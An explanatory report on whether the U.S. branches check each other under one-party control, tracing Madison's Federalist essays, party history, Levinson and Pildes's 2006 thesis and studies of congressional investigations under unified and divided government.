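# Separation of Parties, Not Powers: Whether the Branches of American Government Check Each Other Under One-Party Control

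## What did Madison expect the branches to do, and how did parties change it?

The U.S. Constitution, in force since 1789, divides the national government's work among three branches. Congress, made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate, passes laws and approves spending. The president carries out the laws, commands the armed forces and nominates judges and senior officials. The federal courts decide cases. Each branch also has some power over the others: the president can veto a bill, the Senate can reject a nominee, the House can impeach a president and the Senate can remove him, and judges can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the Constitution. Americans call these powers checks and balances. The usual explanation for why officials use them is rivalry between the branches, since officials who care about their own branch's standing will defend it against the other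 two.

The drafters gave political parties no role in this scheme, but within a dozen years two national parties were fighting over the offices it created. A president and a Speaker of the House from the same party share voters, donors and a record, so the Speaker may be less willing to oppose the president. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that rivalry between the branches mostly fades when the same party controls them.

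Government is *unified* when one party holds the presidency, the House and the Senate, and *divided* when the president's opponents hold at least one chamber of Congress. *Co-partisans* are officials of the same party in different branches. *Oversight* is Congress's monitoring of the executive through hearings, subpoenas, reports and investigations. *Party cohesion* is how much a party's members agree and vote together. It matters because a party can hold all three institutions even when its members disagree.

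### Parchment barriers

James Madison, one of the Constitution's principal drafters, defended it in newspaper essays published in early 1788 as part of *The Federalist*. Opponents had complained that the plan mixed the branches together, and they cited the French jurist Montesquieu, the standard authority on the subject. In *The Federalist 47*, Madison (1788) replied that they had misread him. Montesquieu took Britain as his model, where the king could veto bills and appointed the judges, and one house of Parliament served as the highest court of appeal. Madison concluded that Montesquieu's rule of separation allowed partial overlap and only forbade those who held the whole power of one department from also holding the whole power of another. Every state constitution Madison examined had some overlap, including Virginia's, which declared a strict separation but let the legislature choose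 the governor.

Madison agreed with his opponents that all power in the same hands, "whether of one, a few or many", was tyranny by definition. A group could therefore be a tyrant as easily as a king could. He did not ask whether a party that held two departments through different people would count as the same hands, and much of the later argument depends on the answer.

Two days later, in *The Federalist 48*, Madison (1788) went further and claimed that some overlap between the departments was necessary. Most of the states had relied on exact written descriptions of each department's limits, which he dismissed as "parchment barriers". He thought the legislature was the most likely to cross those limits. Its powers were broad and vaguely defined, so it could pass off an encroachment as ordinary lawmaking, and it controlled the pay of officials in the other departments.

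His evidence came from two states. In Virginia, Thomas Jefferson, who had been governor, reported that the judges and the executive depended on the legislature for their salaries, and some for their jobs. The legislature had taken to deciding disputes that belonged in court and was getting into the habit of directing the executive. In Pennsylvania, a council of censors met in 1783 and 1784 to examine whether officials had followed the state constitution. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, and changed judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed.

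Madison's examples come from only two states, and he admitted that the war might explain some of the Pennsylvania cases. Most of them show legislatures taking power from the other branches. He thought an elected executive with limited powers and a limited term was a much smaller threat, so anyone who now invokes him against an overbearing president is applying his mechanism to a danger that worried him less.

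### Means and motives

According to *The Federalist 51* (1788), if text alone will not keep the departments within their limits, the people who run them must, and they need "constitutional means, and personal motives" to do it. Both Madison and Alexander Hamilton claimed to have written the essay, and the editors of the ratification documents assign it to Madison on internal evidence.

The means are legal powers and protections. Officials in one branch should have as little say as possible in choosing those in another, and should not depend on them for pay. Madison allowed an exception for judges, because the job needs special qualifications and because judges appointed for life soon stop depending on whoever appointed them. The legislature, as the strongest branch, had to be divided into two houses elected in different ways. State legislatures chose senators until the twentieth century.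 The president, as the weaker branch, needed a veto. Madison doubted that an absolute veto would help, because a president might not dare to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The Constitution instead gives the president a veto that two-thirds of each house can override.

Madison wanted to motivate officials by connecting "the interest of the man" with "the constitutional rights of the place", but he gave no worked example. A senator who wants influence, a reputation and another term gets much of this from sitting in a chamber whose votes matter. If a president starts to spend money that Congress never appropriated, the senator's vote on spending is worth less, and so are the favours he can do for his state. He now has a selfish reason to fight the president, even if he likes what the money is buying. This wish to defend or enlarge the power of the branch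 one serves in can be called *institutional ambition*. Public spirit would be welcome too, but the design does not depend on it.

For this to work, the senator's fortunes have to depend more on the power of the Senate than on anything the president can do for him. The rules about appointment and pay help with that, but not when a senator expects to win or lose his seat along with the president.

Madison called dependence on the people the "primary control" on government, and he counted rivalry between the branches among the "auxiliary precautions" that backed it up.

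Madison had already considered the effects of party. In *The Federalist 50*, published the day before, Madison (1788) explained why Pennsylvania's council of censors had failed as a remedy. Several members had held office during the period under review and had backed or opposed the measures they now had to judge. The council split into "two fixed and violent parties", and its records showed the same members opposing each other on question after question, however unrelated. In at least one instance, the legislature rejected the council's reading of the constitution and prevailed. Madison did not expect parties to disappear, since he thought only a general emergency or the end of liberty could extinguish them.

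So Madison knew of a checking body that party had disabled, but he did not apply the lesson to Congress and the president. The most likely reason is in the second half of *The Federalist 51*. He thought that in a country so large, with so many interests and religious sects, factions would be numerous and local, and a majority could seldom combine on any principles except justice and the general good. That was a reasonable guess in 1788, when political rivalries in Britain and the American states followed patterns but had little standing organisation, and nobody had seen a party contest a presidency and a whole legislature across a continent.

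Madison suggested a limited bond between the president and the Senate, so that the Senate would help defend the presidency, the weaker department, "without being too much detached from the rights of its own department". Parties later created much more loyalty across branches than he had proposed.

### From Hamilton's Treasury to Jackson

Parties formed almost at once. Members of the first Congresses divided into supporters and opponents of Treasury Secretary Hamilton and his financial programme. By the mid-1790s these groups had become the Federalists and the Democratic-Republicans, led by Jefferson and Madison. The political theorist Jacob Levy (2022), in *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies*, judges that the founders' idea of separated powers "ran aground almost immediately" and became entangled with the contest between parties.

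In *President v. Congress* (1997), the political scientist Theodore Lowi argues that the early republic was moving toward a British-style fusion of powers. He says Congress treated Hamilton as its own agent, something close to a prime minister, and that Hamilton's reports set the national agenda for decades. But Lowi overstates when he says that a single Federalist party controlled all the branches in the 1790s. Opponents of the administration held a majority in the House from 1793 to 1797, half of George Washington's presidency.

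Parties first disrupted the method for choosing presidents. Under the original rules, each elector (the people whom the states appoint to choose the president) cast two votes without saying which was for president and which for vice president, and the runner-up became vice president. This method suited a ranking of notable men but worked very badly with parties. In 1796 it gave the Federalist John Adams a vice president from the other party, Jefferson. In 1800 every Democratic-Republican elector voted for both Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr, and the two tied. The tie sent the choice to the outgoing House, which still had a Federalist majority and took 36 ballots to choose Jefferson. The Twelfth Amendment, ratified in 1804, had electors vote separately for each office, so a party could safely run candidates for both on one ticket.

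Members of Congress also chose their parties' presidential candidates, in a meeting that critics called King Caucus. As the Federalists faded, the Democratic-Republican nomination came close to deciding the election. If no candidate won a majority of electors, the House would choose the president, at first from the top five candidates and after 1804 from the top three. Lowi concludes that Congress had become the president's real constituency. Madison had warned against this kind of dependence, but he owed his own nomination in 1808 to the caucus. The Democratic-Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress from 1801 to 1825.

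The arrangement broke down in 1824, when the caucus nominee, William Crawford, finished third and the House picked John Quincy Adams over Andrew Jackson, who had won more electoral votes. Jackson beat Adams four years later. By the election of 1832, conventions of delegates from the states had taken over nominations, and electors were pledged in advance to a party's candidate, which made the House much less likely to decide the election. Lowi credits these two changes with giving the presidency a popular base outside Congress. The timing suggests that the pledged electors mattered more, at least at first, because when Jackson won in 1828, voters in all but two states already chose the electors directly, but his party had not yet held a national convention.

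Although the founders distrusted parties, a party gave the president what Madison had said every department should have, a will of its own. Lowi says the party saved the separation of powers by accident, while trying to win elections. But the party that had freed the president from Congress also ran candidates for Congress, and when it won both the presidency and Congress, it could join the two again.

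Jackson's second term shows both effects. In 1834 a Senate with an opposition majority censured him for taking the government's deposits out of the Bank of the United States. In January 1837, with his party in control, the Senate voted to strike the censure from its journal. This is only one episode, and some of the senators were new, but institutional ambition alone would give no reason to expect the reversal.

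### How often one party has held everything

How much this matters depends partly on how common unified government is. The table shows how common it has been in four periods. The counts for 1900–1952 and 1955–2000 come from Levinson and Pildes, and the other two come from tallying the party majorities in each two-year Congress.

| Period | Counted in | Unified | Divided | Share unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
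| 1832–1900 | 34 Congresses | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| 1900–1952 | 26 national elections | 22 | 4 | 85% |
| 1955–2000 | 46 years | 14 | 32 | 30% |
| 2001–2026 | 26 years | 12 | 14 | 46% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The first row counts the Congress of 1841–43 as unified, although the Whigs expelled President John Tyler from their party a few months into it. It counts 1865–67 as divided because Andrew Johnson, a Democrat, succeeded Abraham Lincoln weeks after the term began. The last row counts 2001 and 2002 as divided, although Republicans controlled an evenly split Senate through the vice president's tie-breaking vote until Senator Jim Jeffords left the party in the spring of 2001. The American Interest's *America's Missing Moderates* (2013) counts both years as unified, which would change the row from 12 unified and 14 divided years to 14 unified and 12 divided.

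Despite the even split in the nineteenth century, the party that won the presidency almost always won the House too. The political scientists Engstrom and Kernell point this out in *Manufactured Responsiveness* and trace it to state electoral laws that tied congressional races to the presidential one. In the 17 presidential elections from 1832 to 1896, the party that won the presidency failed to win the House only twice, in 1848 and 1876. Of the 17 divided Congresses, 12 came out of midterm elections, when no presidential candidate was on the ballot.

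One party then controlled both the presidency and Congress for long stretches. Fiorina, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, finds that Republicans had full control for 24 of the 34 years between the elections of 1896 and 1930, and that Democrats dominated the next two decades. Divided government became common in the 1950s. According to a Hoover Institution essay, 13 of the 20 elections from 1954 to 1992 produced it. Between the elections of 1968 and 1992, a Republican president faced at least one Democratic chamber in all but Jimmy Carter's four years.

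Lowi, writing near the end of that era, thought the country finally had the independent branches the framers wanted, because each party had settled into its own branch. He disliked the result, which he blamed for a quarter of a century with almost no major new legislation. He also expected the arrangement to last, but by 2003 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

Since the election of 1832, government has been unified in 53 of 97 Congresses, a little over half. That fits *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, a summary of Levinson and Pildes's article by Pildes's own law school, NYU, which says that one party has been in control more often than not. Unified government covers very different situations, though. The Democratic majorities of the 1960s included many southern conservatives who voted against their own presidents' bills, which a table of party control does not show.

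The biggest change since 2000 is in how long unified government lasts. Republicans held it for four years from 2003. Democrats held it in 2009–10 and 2021–22, and Republicans in 2017–18, and each of these periods ended with the next midterm. The current period began in January 2025, and the next midterm is in November 2026.

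## What does "separation of parties, not powers" claim?

Counting unified and divided Congresses is useful only if officials behave differently in the two. Levinson and Pildes tried to explain why they would in a *Harvard Law Review* article published in June 2006, during unified Republican government. In a line that NYU Law quoted, they wrote that the truth "is closer to the opposite" of what American schoolchildren learn, which is that rivalry between the branches is the genius of the Constitution and the reason American democracy succeeded.

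"Separation of Parties, Not Powers" starts from the observation that only the people in a branch of government, not the branch itself, can want things. Madison never named a mechanism that would make those people want power for their branch. Elections lead them to want certain policies and the success of the party that promises those policies. Conflict between Congress and the president should therefore depend mostly on whether the same party controls both. If this is right, the United States has at least two systems of separated powers, one for divided government and one for unified government, and an election can switch the country from one to the other. The two systems differ more when the parties are more internally united and further apart from each other.

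### Branches and the people in them

Madison wanted each branch to have a will of its own, and lawyers still talk as if Congress guarded its powers as a single person would. Levinson and Pildes object that this assumes Congress will defend its powers without explaining why. Congress is 535 people, and each of them has to decide separately that a stronger Congress is worth some trouble.

The law professor Elizabeth Magill had criticised the same habit a few years earlier, in *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law*. She denied that three undifferentiated branches exercise three essential powers, and argued that anyone assigning a power to an official should first study the influences on that official. This supports Levinson and Pildes's starting point but fits less well with their conclusion. Magill thought government authority was already widely dispersed, so she was not very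 worried that the usual legal doctrines failed to keep it separate. If she is right, much of that authority would remain dispersed even if one party won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

The claim that branches have no will also fits Congress better than the presidency. One person holds the presidency and can immediately use any power it gains, so his interests are nearly the same as the office's. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, George W. Bush's administration claimed that the Constitution itself gave the president wide authority over detention, interrogation and surveillance. Yet Republicans controlled the House, and from 2003 the Senate, and would probably have passed statutes allowing much of what he wanted. Vice President Dick Cheney had long believed that Congress had weakened the presidency too much in the 1970s. He had been President Gerald Ford's chief of staff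 before he entered Congress, and he kept this view as a member of the House.

Party loyalty does not explain why the administration preferred a contested constitutional claim to a favorable statute. Speed or secrecy might explain it, but Cheney's record looks much like the institutional ambition Madison described. So Madison's design may be weak only in Congress. If presidents still want power for their office and members of Congress do not much want it for theirs, unified government would shift power towards the president.

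It is only slightly unfair to say that Madison named no mechanism, because his rules on selection and pay stop a president from punishing a senator but give the senator no reason to care about the Senate. Other parts of *The Federalist* rely on pride for that motive. In essay 66, Hamilton predicted that senators would punish a president who abused their trust over a treaty, counting on their pride if not their virtue. According to essay 57, a representative's pride and vanity attach him to the form of government that gives him his honours.

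Neither essay explains why pride in an office would outweigh a senator's other motives, including the wish for another term. The attachment in essay 57 is to republican government in general, so a representative can feel it even while his own chamber loses its powers.

### What elections reward

Members of Congress keep their jobs by winning elections, and Levinson and Pildes argue that voters reward policy results without caring much which branch produced them. A voter who wants a stricter border is as happy with a presidential order as with a statute. A representative who fights the order because it intrudes on Congress's powers has to explain to that voter why she opposed a policy they both wanted. She also depends on party leaders, donors and primary voters, who care about her party's success.

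An example with numbers invented for this report shows how this could work. Suppose a House member is deciding whether to vote for a subpoena, a legal order that would force the White House to hand over documents. She values a stronger Congress at 10, and her vote has a 2% chance of deciding the outcome, so the expected value of that benefit is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. She loses 3 in support from leaders, donors and primary voters if her vote harms a president of her own party, and gains 3 from them if it harms an opposing president.

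| The president is | Stronger Congress | Party | Home voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her co-partisan | +0.2 | −3 | 0 | −2.8 |
| An opponent | +0.2 | +3 | 0 | +3.2 |
| Her co-partisan, and home voters reward defiance | +0.2 | −3 | +4 | +1.2 |

Her concern for Congress is the same in every row and never changes her vote. Party determines whether the total is positive or negative in the first two rows, and home voters determine it in the last.

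The institutional term is only 0.2 because a stronger Congress benefits all 535 members, including those who voted no, and unless her vote is decisive, it doesn't change whether she gets that benefit. For this term alone to outweigh the party penalty, she would have to value a stronger Congress at more than 150 or have more than a 30% chance of casting the deciding vote.

The second condition is plausible. On a committee split 13 to 12, one defector from the majority can carry the motion if the whole minority supports it. If she knows her vote is decisive, the institutional term rises to 10 and the total to +7. Party leaders would presumably press her harder, raising the penalty above 3. Still, the example's result depends on the 2% figure, and a narrow majority can give a single member a lot of power.

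A harder problem is that a party's success is also a shared benefit. Every Republican in Congress gains when a Republican president does well, including those who did nothing to help him. So why doesn't the same free-rider problem disable parties?

Parties have probably found ways to reward individual members for loyalty. Leaders hand out committee seats, and donors and primary voters can see how a member voted. The loss of 3 falls on her whether or not the subpoena passes, so she does not multiply it by 2%.

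For much of the twentieth century, the longest-serving member of the majority on a congressional committee usually became its chairman. A chairman could oppose a president of his own party without losing the post, and he had a personal stake in his committee's power. House Democrats weakened this system in the 1970s and removed three chairmen in 1975. In 1995, House Republicans limited their chairmen to six years. A member's tie to Congress therefore depends partly on rules that Congress writes for itself, and not only on elections.

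Election results suggest that members now have less to gain from defying a president of their party. In 1984, more than 40% of House districts chose one party's candidate for president and the other's for the House. In 2024, only 16 of 435 did, or about 4%. The voters in the last row of the table, who support a member because she defies a president of her own party, are now rare in most districts.

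A representative who backs a president her constituents support is arguably doing her job, since Madison wanted officials to depend first on the people. But if voters choose a president and a representative for the same reasons, a representative who follows her voters closely will have little reason to resist the president.

### Party and branch as predictors

Levinson and Pildes claim that party is the best single predictor of conflict between Congress and the president, though they concede that it is imperfect. The president answers to a national electorate, a senator to a state and a representative to a district, and they do not all face election in the same year. Parties also contain factions, and Elinson sees some constitutional value in these in *The Merits of Faction*.

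People who doubt that officials care about their branch can explain quarrels within a party by these differences between electorates. A senator who resists her own party's president may simply have different voters. That is often true, but the explanation is too flexible, because one can find something distinctive about any state after the fact. If every quarrel within a party is put down to different electorates, no behaviour could count as evidence of institutional ambition.

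Divided government does not help to separate the two motives, because party and branch interests then favour the same action. In 2016 an evenly split Supreme Court left in place a ruling against President Barack Obama's programme to defer deportations. Paul Ryan, the Republican Speaker of the House, celebrated this as a vindication of Article I, the part of the Constitution that establishes Congress. He may have meant it, but he also led the opposing party in the House and disliked the policy, so his statement is poor evidence for either motive. Watching how members act under unified government, or how the same members act when the presidency changes hands, is more informative.

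The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021), published a month after Joe Biden succeeded Donald Trump, uses the term "situational constitutionalists" for members of Congress whose view of executive power changes when the president does. The essay accepts Levinson and Pildes's description of how checks now work, but argues that this is not how the separation of powers should work, because members ought to defend Congress's powers as members of Congress, whoever is president.

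One practical reason to share this worry is that a grant of power usually outlasts the president who receives it. A friendly Congress can give a president new authority by ordinary legislation, but a later Congress that wants it back needs either the signature of the president who then holds it or enough votes to override a veto. If Congress opposes the president only under divided government, it may be too late to take back the powers it granted under unified government.

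New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government*, written during Trump's first term, takes a stronger position than Levinson and Pildes. It claims, for example, that under unified government there would have been no Watergate investigation, no Church Committee inquiry into the intelligence agencies in the 1970s, and no investigation of the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua.

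All three investigations took place under divided government, but government was divided for 20 of the 24 years from January 1969 to January 1993, all but Jimmy Carter's four. If party made no difference and the investigations fell at random in that period, all three would still be in divided years about 58% of the time, or (20/24)³. So the examples fit the claim but do little to support it.

### At least two systems

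Levinson and Pildes argue that under unified government, Congress and the president work together somewhat as a parliamentary majority and its cabinet do. Divided government restores much of the rivalry Madison wanted between the branches, but party competition motivates it. The Constitution's text is the same in both cases, so the difference isn't visible from the text alone.

"Separation of Parties, Not Powers" refers to "at least" two systems because party control comes in degrees. A president may face opponents in one chamber or both, and his own party may be too divided to help him. Party cohesion mostly affects how far a president can count on his own side, while *polarization*, the distance between the parties' positions, affects how hard the other side fights him. Two united parties that agreed on most policies would have little to fight about even under divided government.

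When the invented House member has a party term of 3, her totals under an opponent and under a co-partisan are 6 apart, and she votes differently in the two cases. If weak parties cut that term to 0.1, her totals become +0.3 and +0.1, and she votes for the subpoena either way. Her small concern for Congress decides her vote once the party term falls below 0.2. Madison's mechanism could therefore work with weak parties even if members cared only a little about their branch, and it would stop working as the parties grew stronger, even if no member came to care less.

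The idea may apply well beyond the United States. In an article whose abstract appears on Election Law Blog, the legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum argues that party and electoral systems can combine powers that a constitution separates, or do the reverse. In parliamentary systems, proportional representation often leaves no party with a majority, so the prime minister has to bargain with other parties to pass laws. France has an elected president and a prime minister who needs the support of the lower house, and from 1997 to 2002 they came from opposing camps. Knowing whether a constitution is presidential or parliamentary may therefore tell us fairly little about how concentrated power is in practice.

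### Why the parties became cohesive again

In the middle of the twentieth century, both American parties were loose coalitions. Southern states had kept most of their Black citizens from voting since around 1900, and nearly everyone they sent to Congress was a Democrat, often far more conservative than Northern Democrats. The Republicans had a liberal wing, mainly in the Northeast. When the House first passed the Civil Rights Act in February 1964, Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. President Lyndon Johnson had made the bill a priority, but 96 of the 248 Democrats who voted opposed it, and it passed with the votes of 138 Republicans.

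Levinson and Pildes trace the return of cohesive parties largely to the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which suspended the literacy tests that southern officials had used to turn Black voters away and sent federal examiners to register them. The new voters mostly supported Democrats and made the party's southern electorate more liberal. Conservative white southerners moved to the Republicans over the following decades. As conservative Democrats and northern liberal Republicans retired, switched parties or lost their seats, each party lost the members who had most often voted with the other side.

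Pildes returned to the subject in *Why the Center Does Not Hold* (2011), where he judged the conflict between the parties to be the most intense since the late nineteenth century. He expected polarization to last, as it has in the fifteen years since, because he attributed it more to this long realignment than to politicians' personalities or election rules.

The realignment of the South probably explains much of the polarization, but not all of it, since members from other regions moved apart too. Gerrymandering, the drawing of district lines to favour a party, cannot be the main cause, though it is a popular rival explanation. The Senate polarized as well, and senators represent whole states, whose borders are not redrawn.

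In Pildes's history, members of the mid-century Congress crossed party lines so often partly because southern states kept millions of citizens from voting. Someone who wants looser parties to strengthen checks and balances would need another way to get them.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Writers before Levinson and Pildes had noticed that parties connect the branches the Constitution separates. Woodrow Wilson, then a scholar of government, complained in *Congressional Government* (1885) that the American system scattered power so widely that nobody could be held responsible for its use. By *Constitutional Government in the United States* (1908), he saw parties as the link that let such a system function. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *Party Government* (1942) that modern democracy was unthinkable without parties, and he wanted stronger American parties.

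Both men saw the separation of powers as an obstacle to effective government and parties as the way around it. Levinson and Pildes accept much of this analysis but ask how party government affects the checks between branches. A party that can carry a programme through Congress may also be able to stop Congress from asking the executive difficult questions.

In 1952, Justice Robert Jackson came closer to the argument of "Separation of Parties, Not Powers." That April, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Jackson agreed with the result and wrote his own opinion, which lawyers mostly remember for its rule on how courts should treat Congress's approval or silence.

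In a less famous passage, Jackson observed that party loyalties, "sometimes more binding than law", extend a president's control into the other branches, and that a president can often win as a political leader what he cannot command under the Constitution. Jackson had seen this himself as Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. He quoted Wilson's remark that a president who rightly interprets the national thought and boldly insists on it is irresistible.

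A few sentences later Jackson warned that only Congress could prevent power from slipping through its fingers, but he did not connect the two remarks. If party loyalty gives the president influence inside Congress, many members may be content to let that happen. Levinson and Pildes's article is largely an attempt to make that connection.

The steel case fits their view fairly well. Several justices relied on the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which set out procedures for labour disputes. Congress had considered letting the president seize plants but rejected the idea. Republicans controlled that Congress and passed the act over Truman's veto. The Democratic Congress of 1952 neither approved the seizure nor stopped it. But the Republicans could not have overridden the veto without many Democratic votes, so party control explains only part of what happened.

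### Can members be loyal to Congress?

Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, praised the article as novel in the legal literature but thought it might overstate its thesis in places. As NYU Law reported, he pointed to Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who had tried to protect Congress's powers under Bush "though without notable success".

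Specter's example is evidence against the claim that members of Congress do not care about their branch. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Congress will not check a president of its own party, because his efforts mostly failed. His later career fits the argument about elections fairly well, since he left the Republican Party in 2009 after concluding that he would probably lose its next primary.

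Other legal scholars develop the objection through institutional loyalty, which they define as a disposition to judge what one ought to do by what is good for the institution one serves in, and to act accordingly. This is broader than institutional ambition, since a loyal official may think that restraint serves the institution better than more power. In the subpoena example, a loyal member would get something from doing her part whether or not her vote is decisive, so the 2% would not apply. If this loyalty is worth more than 2.8 to her, she votes for the subpoena against a president of her own party.

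Some of the best evidence for such loyalty comes from inside the executive branch. In March 2004 two of Bush's senior aides went to the hospital room of Attorney General John Ashcroft, a conservative Republican who was in intensive care, and asked him to reauthorise a surveillance programme. He refused because he thought it legally flawed. His deputy, James Comey, agreed, and Bush later changed the programme. In 2011 two of Obama's appointees, Jeh Johnson at the Defense Department and Caroline Krass at the Justice Department, told him that he needed Congress's authorisation to continue air strikes in Libya, but he continued them without it.

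Party loyalty and personal advantage don't easily explain what these officials did. But they were defending their departments' legal standards against a president in their own branch, while Madison's design depended on members of Congress doing something comparable from outside the executive branch.

Congress improved its ability to oversee a president of its own party in 1946, when Democrats held both chambers and the presidency. The Legislative Reorganization Act of that year cut the number of standing committees from 48 to 19 in the House and from 33 to 15 in the Senate, gave the remaining ones clearer responsibilities and more staff, and strengthened oversight of the executive. Many members lost a chairmanship or a committee seat. Democrats and Republicans both argued that the executive had grown while Congress stood still.

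The political scientist Eric Schickler studied 42 changes to Congress's internal organisation between 1889 and 1990. He found that at least nine were made partly to serve the interests of Congress or one of its chambers, as distinct from those of a party or individual members. That is about a fifth of the changes, enough that institutional interests should not be dismissed as a motive.

But most of these reforms were long-term investments in staff and committees, and members could vote for them without embarrassing a particular president. Most also date from periods when the parties were less cohesive than they are now. Even scholars who defend the idea of institutional loyalty admit that they had to go back about seventy years for their main example from Congress, and that such loyalty seems much weaker there today than in the courts or the executive. The objection is therefore weakest for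 Congress, the branch that matters most to Levinson and Pildes's argument.

It does raise the possibility that causation runs in both directions. Members may have become more partisan partly because a career in Congress became less attractive for its own sake. If members can earn far more as lobbyists after leaving office, for example, they have less reason to care about the condition they leave Congress in. The incentives Levinson and Pildes describe would then be present in Congress today without being a permanent feature of democratic politics.

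People who agreed in 2006 that Congress was too passive disagreed about how to fix it. The columnist David Broder, quoted on the constitutional law blog Balkinization (2006), summarised the congressional scholars Thomas Mann and Norman Ornstein as arguing that the country mainly needed new members committed to Congress as an institution. Pildes thought it was useless to blame individual members or urge them to be more responsible. He wanted to change the rules and institutions around them, for instance by giving the minority party tools of oversight. The reorganisation of 1946 gives some support to both sides, because it passed only with the help of members who cared about Congress, and the committees and staff it created outlasted those members.

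## Does Congress investigate a president of its own party less?

A congressional committee can open an investigation without the president's signature or the other chamber's agreement. Every Senate committee has been able to issue subpoenas since the reorganisation of 1946, and every House committee since 1974. This makes investigation one of the easiest checks for Congress to use. It is also one of the easiest for researchers to count. If party loyalty weakens this check, committees should investigate less when one party controls both branches. They generally do, but the size of the drop depends a good deal on what researchers count.

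Some studies count all oversight, including routine hearings on how an agency runs its grants, while others count only investigations of alleged misconduct. The difference matters because a Congress of the president's party may do less oversight simply because it likes what the agencies are doing and has less to correct. Robert McGrath (2013), who studied House and Senate hearings from 1947 to 2006, argued that committees hold oversight hearings mainly when they disagree with agencies about policy and when hearings are easy to hold. But agreement on policy doesn't explain why a committee would overlook an abuse of power, so counts of misconduct hearings are a better test of Levinson and Pildes's argument.

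### Why Mayhew found little difference

Joel Aberbach's *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1990) connected the long rise in oversight with larger congressional staffs and with more frequent divided government, which made laws harder to pass and gave members more reason to investigate instead. The two causes are hard to separate. Government was unified from January 1961 to January 1969 and divided for the next eight years, during which the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 gave committees more staff. So the divided years might well have had more oversight whichever party held the White House.

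David Mayhew reached a different answer in *Divided We Govern* (1991). He looked for major, heavily publicised investigations of the executive between 1946 and 1990, and found them about as often under unified government as under divided government. Most later work on the subject is partly a reply to that finding.

Mayhew's result depends first on a high threshold. *Investigating the President* (Kriner and Schickler 2014) explains that he included an investigation only if it got 20 or more days of front-page coverage in the *New York Times*. A scandal that large is hard for any majority to ignore, and the count leaves out the smaller inquiries that a friendly chairman can quietly drop. An inquiry that barely qualified also counts the same as one that ran for a year.

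The threshold may also favour unified government. Kriner and Schickler cite research showing that the press gives extra prominence to criticism of a president by members of his own party. If so, an inquiry led by his own party would reach the front page more easily than the same inquiry led by his opponents.

Mayhew's list also covers no period of unified government with strongly polarized parties, which is the situation that matters most for Levinson and Pildes. Government was divided throughout his last ten years, from 1981 to 1990, when the parties were becoming more polarized. His years of unified government all came earlier, when the parties were less cohesive.

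Looser parties gave committee chairmen the freedom and a reason to investigate their own president. J. William Fulbright, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, held hostile hearings on Lyndon Johnson's interventions in the Dominican Republic and Vietnam. Before Mayhew's period, the conservative Democrats Martin Dies and Howard Smith had investigated Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal agencies, which they disliked about as much as Republicans did. The coalition of southern Democrats and Republicans was strong enough in both chambers to make such inquiries practical.

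Some of the investigations Mayhew counted under unified government were also not aimed at the sitting president. In 1953, with Republicans newly in control of the White House and Congress, Senator William Jenner of Indiana investigated Soviet spy rings of the 1940s, when Democrats had run the government. The inquiry was hardly a check on Eisenhower, whose administration "more or less waved the effort along", as Mayhew put it.

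### Counts with a wider net

Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz reanalysed Mayhew's list in 2008, measuring how intense each investigation was instead of only whether it passed the threshold, and their result differed from his. *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* (2013), by David Parker and Matthew Dull, summarises their finding that investigations rise with partisan conflict between the branches, though the strength of the parties and the rules of each chamber affect the size of the increase.

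Parker and Dull compiled a broader list for a 2009 paper, with 1,015 investigative hearings held between 1947 and 2004. They recorded how often Congress investigated, for how many days, and how many pages it published. According to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond*, divided government was associated with more frequent and longer investigations in the House but not in the Senate. Congress also investigated popular presidents less.

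*Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*, their 2013 paper, covers only House committees over the same years. It found that the House investigated less under unified government. Committees whose agencies have broad discretion under the law investigated more, while committees that mostly distribute benefits to members' districts investigated less. This last finding makes sense if members of those committees, whatever their party, depend on the agencies' goodwill for projects at home.

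Kriner and Schickler's 2017 book, also called *Investigating the President*, has the longest record. It covers every congressional investigation of the executive they could identify from 1898 to 2014, which totaled nearly 12,000 days of hearings, according to their article for the political science site Good Authority. Throughout that period, Congress investigated more under divided government, and the gap was wider when the parties were more polarized. From 1898 to 1936, and again after 1981, a president's allies in Congress routinely ignored calls for serious investigations, but from the late 1930s through the 1970s, Congress regularly investigated alleged misconduct even under unified government.

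Levinson and Pildes claimed that party control matters more when parties are cohesive and far apart. The longer record supports this claim better than a simple difference between unified and divided government would, because it shows a similar pattern in two polarized periods separated by more than forty years.

Congress tends to investigate a president of its own party less, but there are large exceptions. In the 1920s a Senate with a Republican majority investigated the Teapot Dome scandal, in which Warren Harding's interior secretary had taken bribes for oil leases. Robert La Follette, a Republican, proposed the inquiry, and Thomas Walsh, a Democrat, led it. La Follette belonged to a progressive faction that often opposed the party's leaders, so the Republican majority was less united than its size suggests.

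Frances Lee's *Presidents and Party Teams* (2013), which covers a shorter and more recent period, 2001 to 2013, also found that Congress investigated what Lee called "executive misbehavior" more under divided government. Each party controlled the whole government for a time in those years and then lost part of it, so a difference between Republicans and Democrats is unlikely to explain the result.

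### Going after the last president

Congress holds many oversight hearings under unified government, and party loyalty alone doesn't explain them. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) offer an explanation in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*. Under divided government, agencies make many decisions that the majority in Congress dislikes but cannot reverse, because the president would veto the bill. When its party wins the White House, the majority can use committee hearings to press the new appointees to undo those decisions.

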